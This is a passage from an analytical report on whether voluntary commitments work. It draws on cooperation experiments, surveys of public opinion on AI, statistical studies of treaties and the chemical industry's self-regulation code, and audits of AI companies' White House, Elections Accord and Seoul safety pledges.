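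Most players joined, and 90% of production choices stayed within the pledged limit. Yet average production was 23.6 units with pledges and 23.5 without, while 19.2 would have been best for the group. The average pledged limit was 25.4 units, more than players produced without pledges. Compliance was high but production didn't fall, for the reason Downs and colleagues gave, which is that players promised little they wouldn't have done anyway. Fines for exceeding the limit raised compliance to 98% but did not reduce production, since players could avoid a fine by setting a loose limit or not joining.

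These two experiments fit the theory's prediction that pledges work in assurance games and fail in prisoner's dilemmas. But they also differ in group size, country and rules, so they can't show that the type of game caused the difference in results. Del Ponte and colleagues mention a threshold game in which pledges that needed everyone's approval made no difference. They also mention an experiment in which people gave more when they negotiated one commitment for the whole group than when each set their own. AI companies mostly set their own commitments, because they write their own safety frameworks.

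Public review of pledges might make them more ambitious. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports an experiment in which 195 students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five, and some graded one another's conduct from 1 to 6. Review raised the targets they set and the amounts they pledged, but had less effect on what they paid. It worked best when players knew that the grading would follow their final payments. Contributions were then 19% higher than without review, which cut the risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, though this difference too could be due to chance. Groups with even one or two free riders nearly always did badly, because the others noticed and cut their own payments.

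Less formal communication can also help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which players, even in culturally mixed groups, did better when they could tell one another how they felt about the group's prospects. This communication did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

### From students to states

We can infer little about what a government would give up from the amounts that students pay. Del Ponte and colleagues' players earned an average of about 11 Singapore dollars for half an hour, while a state that slows its AI development may think it is risking its security. Students may also be more generous than governments. With a range of 100 to 200 chips, a purely self-interested player would have bought none, but the average student bought nearly eight.

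The explanation for why uncertainty about the threshold weakens cooperation is more likely to apply to states, because it depends more on incentives than on the psychology of students. If a sacrifice by one state barely changes the chance of disaster, that state has little self-interested reason to make it, whoever decides. The comparison is still loose, since nobody knows whether AI has a sharp threshold, such as a level of capability at which people lose control. If it does, these games suggest that evidence about where it lies would help cooperation more than a more exact estimate of the damage, and that ambiguous capability tests would leave rivals in a prisoner's dilemma.

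Governments would also know less than the students, who knew the range of possible thresholds and the odds within it. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether hiding the odds makes cooperation harder, according to the review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. The students could also see exactly what everyone had paid, so they didn't face the verification problem that makes arms control so rare.

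The games also lacked rivalry. No student gained from another's loss, while a state that races alone may gain at its rival's expense. In addition, the players' contributions were added together, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, American restraint would not offset the danger from a Chinese system, or vice versa. Both differences make cooperation over AI harder than in the games. But a few governments that deal with one another for decades have ways to build trust that strangers in a computer room lack.

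States also act through representatives. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, let groups elect the people who would play for them. Voters favoured selfish players, who contributed less and left fairer players to cover most of the shortfall. If real voters do the same, negotiators may be tougher than the people they represent.

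### What the public in the two countries wants

A leader negotiating an AI agreement would have to consider public opinion at home. *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* surveyed people in seven countries on how they want AI regulated. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference, so the two publics whose governments matter most were the least keen on international rules. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to put safety ahead of innovation. Those who generally favoured international cooperation, even if it meant giving up some sovereignty, were more likely to want international rules. Alarm about AI may therefore increase demand for safety more than demand for a treaty.

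Americans' answers depend on the question. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. On a scale of importance, 78% rated oversight of the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated US leadership in AI at 6 or more. Respondents were also asked who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The choices included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. Among people who chose one of the options for oversight, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. But the most common single answer was "none of the above", and trusting a partnership to run AI systems is different from supporting a treaty that limits them.

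Many Americans say they would accept some loss of competitive position. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead to China. That question was about domestic rules. A University of Maryland survey asked about an international treaty, though only on lethal autonomous weapons. After seeing arguments for and against, 74% of respondents wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning these weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats differed little, but overall support had fallen from 81% in 2024.

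Evidence from China is more limited. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports a 2024 survey that asked students at leading Chinese universities whether they would support a worldwide pause of six months or more in developing "large-scale AI systems". About 35% agreed and 43% disagreed, whereas around 60% of Americans had supported such a pause in a YouGov poll. However, 61% of the Chinese students thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. These students may include future officials and engineers, but they don't represent the Chinese public, and people can believe that cooperation is necessary without supporting any particular limit.

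## Statistical studies of earlier treaties and industry pledges

Outside the laboratory, comparisons of signatories with non-signatories have to correct for the selection effect, and researchers often disagree about how to do it.

### Treaties in general

The widest comparison is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. They then pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Most treaties had failed to achieve their aims, and only those on trade and finance had consistently succeeded. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that looked likely to help treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security.

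The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties. The finding about enforcement may partly reflect a selection effect, since governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply.

Some pooled results are odd enough to suggest that the original studies did not remove all such bias. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably caused a rise in child labour. That is possible, but governments may also have started counting working children more carefully after signing.

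### Matching, selection models and instruments

A made-up example shows what researchers do about selection. Suppose 100 companies sign a pledge to let outsiders test their products, and 100 do not. A year later, the numbers that allow outside testing are:

| | Signed | Did not sign | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 points |
| Small companies | 6 of 20 (30%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 10 points |
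| All companies | 62 of 100 (62%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 34 points |

The overall gap in testing between signers and non-signers is 34 percentage points. But most signers are large, and large companies do more testing whether they sign or not. Matching each signer with a non-signer of the same size reduces the gap to 10 points, so the other 24 came from size.

Matching can adjust only for traits that researchers have measured. Suppose some companies were already keen on testing before the pledge, and researchers can't tell which. Suppose also that among large companies, 80% of the keen ones and 40% of the others test, with or without a pledge. If 60 of the 80 large signers were keen, we would expect 48 + 8 = 56 of them to test. If 10 of the 20 large non-signers were keen, we would expect 8 + 4 = 12 of them to test. These numbers match the table, so the pledge may have had no effect on large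 companies, and the same could be true of small ones.

Researchers can use a selection model to estimate this hidden keenness. A company that signs even though its size and record suggest it wouldn't is probably keener than it looks. If such companies also test more than their size would predict, researchers attribute the extra testing to keenness and subtract it from the pledge's estimated effect. The result depends on an assumption about how keenness varies between companies, and nobody can check that assumption directly.

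Researchers can also look for an instrument, which is something that makes companies more likely to sign but doesn't otherwise affect whether they test. Suppose the organisers had invited a random half of the companies to sign, and the invited companies were 40 percentage points more likely to sign and 4 points more likely to test. Every 100 invitations would then have produced 40 extra signers and 4 extra testers, so signing would have led one in ten of those extra signers to start testing. Outside experiments, good instruments are hard to find because most things that make a company sign also affect its conduct in other ways.

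### Does an IMF commitment constrain or screen?

Political scientists have argued over these methods in studies of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for things like imports. They can't withdraw the promise, and the IMF does not directly reward them for making it or punish them for refusing.

In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in 76%. After adjusting for measured differences such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans, Simmons (2000) estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She thought governments kept their word because breaking it would damage their reputation with markets.

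von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the treaty mostly picks out governments that would have behaved well anyway. The IMF usually urged countries to lift their restrictions first and sign afterwards. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before they did so. She built a selection model to allow for traits that nobody had measured, such as a government's commitment to free-market policies. It put the effect of signing at 13 points in a country's first year without restrictions and at almost nothing from the second year on. By her estimate, selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the apparent effect.

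Simmons and Hopkins (2005) dispute this in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign because it means to comply, then face a crisis it did not foresee and keep complying because it has signed. They also think the treaty could have caused good behaviour before signing, if governments were preparing to join. This explanation is harder to reconcile with von Stein's finding that countries restricted payments more often in later years than in the year they signed.

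Their statistical objections are stronger. Von Stein's model included a variable that predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes its estimates unreliable. She had also changed more than the correction for selection. Simmons and Hopkins ran her model without that correction and got an effect of 16.4 points for countries a year past their last restriction, compared with 12.9 when it was included. Most of the fall from Simmons's 27 points therefore came from other choices, such as how to allow for the time since a country last had restrictions.

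Simmons and Hopkins then matched new signatories with countries that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and had similar income, growth and trade policy, among other things. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. But the margin of error runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and the comparison excludes about a third of the 66 signatories because they had no good match. Matching also can't rule out hidden differences in political will, although Simmons and Hopkins used openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system as rough measures of it.

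Signing probably helped some governments resist the temptation to break their commitments for a year or two. Its effect was much smaller than the raw gap of 50 points, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much smaller.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The statistics are even less conclusive for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the treaty closest to the problem of frontier AI. Under the NPT, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept international inspection. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) compiled 13 quantitative studies of whether it works, which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* summarises. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

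According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn. The treaty's supporters argue that inspections deter cheating by reducing each state's uncertainty about what the others are doing.

But selection could produce much the same record, because a government that wants the bomb has a reason to stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Nearly every other country is a member, so researchers have very few non-members to match with members, and more sophisticated statistics can't make up for that.

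### The chemical industry's pledge

AI pledges resemble industry codes more than treaties in that competing companies make them under public pressure. The best-studied code is Responsible Care. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a code that every member had to follow. It contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and a decade later the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

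*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's code with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that American factories must report by law, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Selection worked in the opposite direction from the IMF case, perhaps because heavy polluters had more to gain from the code's good reputation.

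Members then improved no faster than non-members, and on some estimates they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after joining or leaving, so there is better evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm. Meanwhile, the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report a large cut that the code did nothing to cause.

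Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a more negative conclusion in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. In the 2013 published version, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9%, while pollution from all plants was falling by about 4% a year. An earlier version found no reduction on average. One of their instrumental variables was whether a plant's parent company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. This instrument is open to question, because companies that joined the association early may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution.

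The same researchers found that the code did reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. The researchers used regulatory pressure over pollution as their instrument, reasoning that it would push companies to join without otherwise affecting accidents. Matching also suggested that the code made plants safer, but gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66.

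Companies may have taken the code more seriously on accidents than on emissions because an explosion destroys their own plant, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, we might expect AI companies to keep a promise to protect their model weights from theft better than a promise to prevent harms that fall mainly on people outside the company.

The code also seems to have protected companies' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the industry adopted the code. This might be because safety improved, but the code could also have protected members that had improved very little.

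### When outsiders began to check

An industry spokesman responded to King and Lenox in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would now verify a new security programme. From 2005, the association required every member to have an outside auditor certify its management system.

Third-party certification made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach on 1,136 plants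 and found no significant effect on accidents.

One likely reason is that auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, not that it met any particular level of emissions. The law had also caught up with much of the code, so auditors were enforcing little that companies weren't already legally required to do. Quality Digest reported that 87% of the code went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002.

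Certification has a better record elsewhere. Potoski and Prakash, and separately Toffel, found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut pollution more than uncertified plants. The chemical industry modelled its own certificate on this standard. Outside checks may help in some settings, but Responsible Care's record is a reason not to assume that they will.

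### A pledge run by the government

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a different kind of voluntary programme from 1991 to 1995. EPA's *The 33/50 Program* explains that the agency asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies again set their own goals, but the programme had a numerical national target with a deadline, which anyone could check against the emissions reports.

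In its final report, EPA (1999) said the programme had exceeded its goals. But it measured progress from 1988, so it counted cuts companies made before the programme began. It could also claim success without showing that participants had done better than non-participants.

Studies disagree about whether the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program caused participants to cut their releases. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants. The difference was smaller when they measured participation by company instead of by plant. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) concluded that participation had not caused the decline in releases. They looked only at plants whose parent companies had signed up, so they could have missed a benefit that spread to all of a company's plants.

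*Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) reviews the wider research on such schemes. Where researchers have found an effect, it has generally been small, and the more successful schemes were backed by community pressure and a threat of regulation. Morgenstern and Pizer studied seven schemes in the United States, Europe and Japan in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* and concluded that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory rules.

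### Slow effects and effects on non-members

Defenders of voluntary pledges can argue that these comparisons understate a pledge's effect, because non-members will also improve if the pledge changes what the public expects of the whole industry. If a pledge raised outside testing by ten points among signers and non-signers alike, for example, a comparison of the two groups would put its effect at zero.

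Something like this may have happened with Responsible Care. King and Lenox found that non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. They suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. That would be a benefit of the code, but many other changes at the time, including changes in environmental law and in public access to emissions data, could also explain the improvement.

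Pledges might also work slowly, as managers who began their careers under a code rise to senior posts. King and Lenox had only six or seven years of data after the code began, but the later pollution study covered more than a decade and its results were less favourable. Hoffman and colleagues found that effective treaties worked through socialisation and shared norms rather than slower legal processes. This supports the idea that norms matter, but gives less reason to wait decades for a disappointing treaty to start working.

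### What the more successful agreements had in common

King and Lenox contrast the chemical code with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators regulate themselves. Rees, who studied the institute in detail, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. A government regulator backed the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute also had few members, and they faced little economic competition. There are also few AI companies, but they compete fiercely.

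In a later article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules. Given the certification results, it seems important that the checks cover the outcome people care about. For an AI company, that might mean testing whether a model's safeguards stop dangerous requests, as well as confirming that the company has a procedure for reviewing them.

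Outsiders also need data to judge whether a pledge works. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies publish much less data that can be compared across companies, so a similar pledge on AI could fail for years without researchers being able to show it.

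The IMF case suggests that a pledge also benefits from a demanding condition for entry. Responsible Care admitted heavy polluters that promised to improve, whereas the IMF generally expected governments to lift their restrictions before they signed. Even if von Stein is right that signing did little to change what governments did afterwards, markets could tell from it which governments had already lifted their restrictions. An AI pledge open only to companies that had passed an outside test would be informative in the same way.

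## The White House pledges: company scores and why they differ

Wang and colleagues had no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions reports, so they judged the White House signatories by what the companies had published. They applied thirty yes-or-no indicators to each of the sixteen companies, for 480 judgements in all.

The researchers began with technical reports, company policies, blog posts and model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits). They then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find what each company had done on each indicator since the start of 2023, and checked the pages it linked to. They ignored leaks and press reports so that companies would control their own scores by deciding what to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

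Two of the researchers scored all 480 items independently. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded points at random to 53% of the items would have agreed about half the time. The vague wording of the pledges caused much of the disagreement. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies mean little.

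The average company met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53.3%. In the table, "Forum" is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The last column counts the points a company received for items that did not apply to it.

| Company | Signed | Forum member | Indicators met | Score | Met because not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83.3% | 0 |
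| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80.0% | 4 |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 76.7% | 0 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73.3% | 0 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 53.3% | 4 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% | 4 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% | 4 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 | 46.7% | 7 |
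| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 43.3% | 4 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 12 | 40.0% | 4 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% | 4 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13.3% | 0 |

These scores come from the item-by-item grid in the full version of the paper, because the figures differ between versions and sometimes within one. The full version's text gives Microsoft 83.3%, ten points more than the grid does. The published conference paper by Wang and colleagues gives the average as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the text, while the abstract on the journal's website gives 52%. The grid's total of 256 points out of 480 matches the 53.3%, and its scores reproduce the group averages in the published text.

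Adobe scores 36.7% in the grid but 35% in another table, which weights the eight commitments equally even though some contain two indicators and others seven. That method lowers the overall average to 49% and puts Microsoft ahead of Google, but the same six companies stay at the top.

### Which promises scored well

| Commitment | Average score | Item most companies met | Item fewest companies met |
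|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI-made audio and images | 92% | Labels for images: 15 of 16 | Labels for audio: 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | What the model can do: 16 | Severe-risk evaluations: 5 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | AI safety research: 12 | Empowered trust and safety team: 2 |
| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum: 16 | Sharing non-public information with government: 2 |
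| Red-teaming | 35% | Testing by outsiders: 8 | Testing for every listed risk: 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research: 9 | Helping citizens understand AI: 0 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing scheme: 7 | Starting a new scheme: 4 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Security practices for weights: 5 | Detecting insider threats: 2 |

The score for labelling is high partly because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to eight companies whose flagship models made neither audio nor images. The other eight still averaged about 84% on the items that applied to them. Apple scored zero because it had said it would label AI-made images but had not shown that it was doing so.

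A similar decision explains why the paper has two averages for weight security. Palantir received all three points because the researchers did not think it developed frontier models. Including those points raises the average from 16.7%, the figure in the abstracts, to 22.9%. In total, companies received 36 of their 256 points for items that did not apply. Leaving those items out would lower the overall average to 49.5%.

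Other scoring choices made companies look worse. The companies had promised either to start a reward scheme for people who report flaws in AI systems or to add AI to a scheme they already had. The researchers scored these options separately, so Google received only half marks for extending its existing scheme. If either option counts as keeping the promise, half of the companies kept it, and the average score for this promise rises from 34% to 50%.

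The score of zero for helping citizens understand AI also reflects a strict test. OpenAI received no point for the $2 million AI education fund it had set up with Microsoft, because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

Public reporting offers the clearest comparison between easy and difficult promises, because the promise itself was to publish. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them, and fifteen listed prohibited uses. Only five published evaluations of severe risks, such as help with weapons or harm to children, and only five published results from adversarial testing. Those results take more work to produce and may embarrass the company. But reluctance is only one possible explanation, because the pledge let companies withhold dangerous details and some may have had no such evaluations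 to report.

The promise on weight security scored lowest, although the chemical industry's record gave some reason to expect that companies would keep it better than most. The low score is only weak evidence against that expectation, because companies may guard their weights well without saying how. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met every security item, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. Meta and Stability AI also have less to guard because they release the weights of their flagship models, although the pledge still covers their unreleased models.

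### Early signatories and Forum members

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74.4% on average, and the other ten companies scored 40.7%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. The two comparisons are almost the same, because the Forum's members are all the July signatories except Inflection.

To separate the effect of signing early from that of joining the Forum, we would need companies that did only one of the two. Inflection, which signed early but did not join, is the only one. Its score of 36.7% is close to those of the later signatories, which might suggest that signing early made no difference by itself. But it is only one company, and most of the documents the researchers found about it dated from 2023.

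The July group had two more months to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues doubt this explains the gap, since both groups had at least fifteen months. They suspect the pledges suited the July group's businesses better. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The Frontier Model Forum may have helped its members keep their pledges. Wang and colleagues note that it publishes technical reports intended partly to do this. Its four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged 78.3%, while Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, each scored 66.7%. Membership could explain the gap, but so could the founders having been more committed from the start. They founded the Forum in the same month that they signed the pledges, so the timing does not show which explanation is right.

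Forum members lead partly because membership itself earned each company two points for sharing information. Without those two indicators, members average 72.6% and the others 42.1%, so the gap shrinks only from 34 percentage points to 30. Companies also received points for indicators that did not apply to them, and most of those points went to companies outside the Forum. Leaving those indicators out widens the gap to 40 percentage points.

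### Business model and resources

Only the six Forum members and Nvidia described internal red-teaming that covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Five of the six Forum members published evaluations of severe risks, and none of the ten companies outside the Forum did.

This fits the idea that the pledges suited some businesses better than others. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has more reason to test whether its product could help someone make a pathogen than Adobe has with an image generator. Scale AI had tested other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers scored it on Donovan, its own tool for military and intelligence planning, and found no evidence of internal testing. Its zero on that item is therefore weak evidence of how well it can test models.

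But business model can't fully explain the scores. Cohere and Inflection both made general-purpose language models, and they averaged 40%, about the same as the other companies outside the Forum. Money can't fully explain the scores either, since Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last, and Anthropic scored above the much larger Amazon.

The two factors may matter more together. The Forum's members all build general-purpose models and can afford staff to test them and write up the results. Cohere and Inflection had suitable products but much less money. Apple and Nvidia could afford the work but mostly sold other things. This seems the most plausible explanation for the scores, but it comes from looking at sixteen companies after the fact. The effects of the two factors also can't be separated from those of other things the six members have in common, such as public attention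 and a stronger interest in shaping future regulation.

### What companies did and what they published

Salesforce reported nineteen internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but it scored zero for red-teaming because its documents did not show what the tests covered or how it had organised them. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for outside testing by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, though Salesforce may well have done more testing than some of them.

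Amazon received no point for outside testing, although Wang and colleagues record elsewhere that it had reported external red-teaming without giving the results. In January 2025, four weeks after the cut-off, Amazon (2025) told the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, that it had worked with other companies on ways to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Publishing the details of this work before the cut-off might have raised its score.

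A score can also overstate how well a company keeps its pledges. OpenAI scored 100% for red-teaming based on its documents about o1. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week. The score could not have reflected this because the researchers excluded press reports and looked at a different model.

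Reviewers have even disagreed about what a company's documents show. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's reward scheme for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks because they read the scheme as covering those problems. A change to the scheme probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since the document they cite dates from 2023. Stein-Perlman also thought most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly, because the wording was loose enough to allow a scheme that left out many serious problems.

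*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores a different set of company documents, warns that reviewers who take documents at face value may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate one that promises a lot and doesn't follow through. Because the errors run in both directions, we can't correct for them by raising or lowering every score.

Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for good acts without deducting points for conduct that undermined those acts. Meta earned the point for protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

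The audit didn't score companies before the pledges, so it can't show how much the pledges changed their behavior. Some of the evidence it credited is older than the pledges. Meta earned two points for a climate partnership and an AI course that it had announced in 2022, and Salesforce earned one for joining a child-protection task force, based on a 2019 document. Google told the Brennan Center that its commitments built on work it had started in 2014.

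Researchers could try to build a "before" score by applying the same indicators to documents from before July 2023, although any improvement would partly reflect a change in how much companies published. Old documents may be hard to find, since companies often withdraw or replace them.

### The AI Elections Accord

A second set of voluntary pledges has had a similar review. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI-made content about elections. *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* covers audio, video and images that fake candidates or officials, or that mislead people about how to vote. The 27 eventual signatories included AI developers, social media platforms and the chip designer Arm. They made eight commitments, such as assessing their models, detecting and labelling deceptive content, and telling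 the public what they were doing.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviews what the companies reported on three occasions. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner asked them about their progress, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website that September. Only twelve answered the Brennan Center's request in December.

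Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. This figure is not comparable with the 53.3% for the White House pledges, because a company could address a commitment without showing that it had met it. The reviewers then rated whether each answer showed that the company had met the commitment, partly met it, or not met it. They took every claim on trust and could not check most of them, because the accord set no common measures and gave outsiders no right to audit.

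Many of the low ratings reflect a lack of reporting. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report. A missing report counts more against a company here than in the White House audit, because the accord's signatories had explicitly promised transparency. But it does not show that the company failed to detect or remove fakes.

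A company's rating can depend on how much detail it gives. Google received a "partly met" on its promise to educate the public for a general sentence about media literacy in its update for the website. It received a "met" on the same promise for its reply to Warner, which described information panels about elections and a €25 million investment in media literacy.

The Brennan Center was better at handling promises that did not apply to a company. For example, it did not expect Arm to have a policy on deceptive posts, so it marked that item "not applicable" instead of giving Arm full marks.

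Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, three of the four highest scorers on the White House pledges, reported on all three occasions. So did TikTok, LG AI Research and ElevenLabs, a young company that makes synthetic voices. ElevenLabs' record suggests that a company does not need to be large to report on its promises. Political fakes are also an obvious risk for a company that sells synthetic voices, which fits the idea that companies do better on promises close to their main business.

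It is also hard to tell whether the accord changed what companies did. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) reported that many signatories had already announced measures like those they were promising. TikTok already banned AI fakes of public figures in political endorsements, and OpenAI did not allow people to use its tools for political campaigning. Meta had announced the week before that it would label images from leading AI tools.

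The accord's effect on elections is even harder to judge. The Brennan Center acknowledges there is no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. The companies' precautions may have helped, but the danger may also have been smaller than people feared.

### Later reviews

The more recent *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the design of voluntary commitments, including the White House and Seoul pledges, and rates it as "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. Its main criticism is that AI companies decide what safety means, test themselves against their own standards and interpret the results. That is a good reason to distrust companies' own claims of compliance, but it is not evidence of which companies kept their word.

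The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on safety more broadly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the institute's latest index with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The same three companies led the White House audit, but there OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful.

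Between two editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company's rank can change because its rivals have changed. Still, neither company's size or basic business is likely to have changed enough to explain these moves, so managers' choices probably also matter.

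## The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies made further promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The main one was that each would publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easier to check than the White House pledges because it specified a document and a deadline.

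### What the companies promised

In the text announced by the UK and South Korean governments, each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced. Each would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

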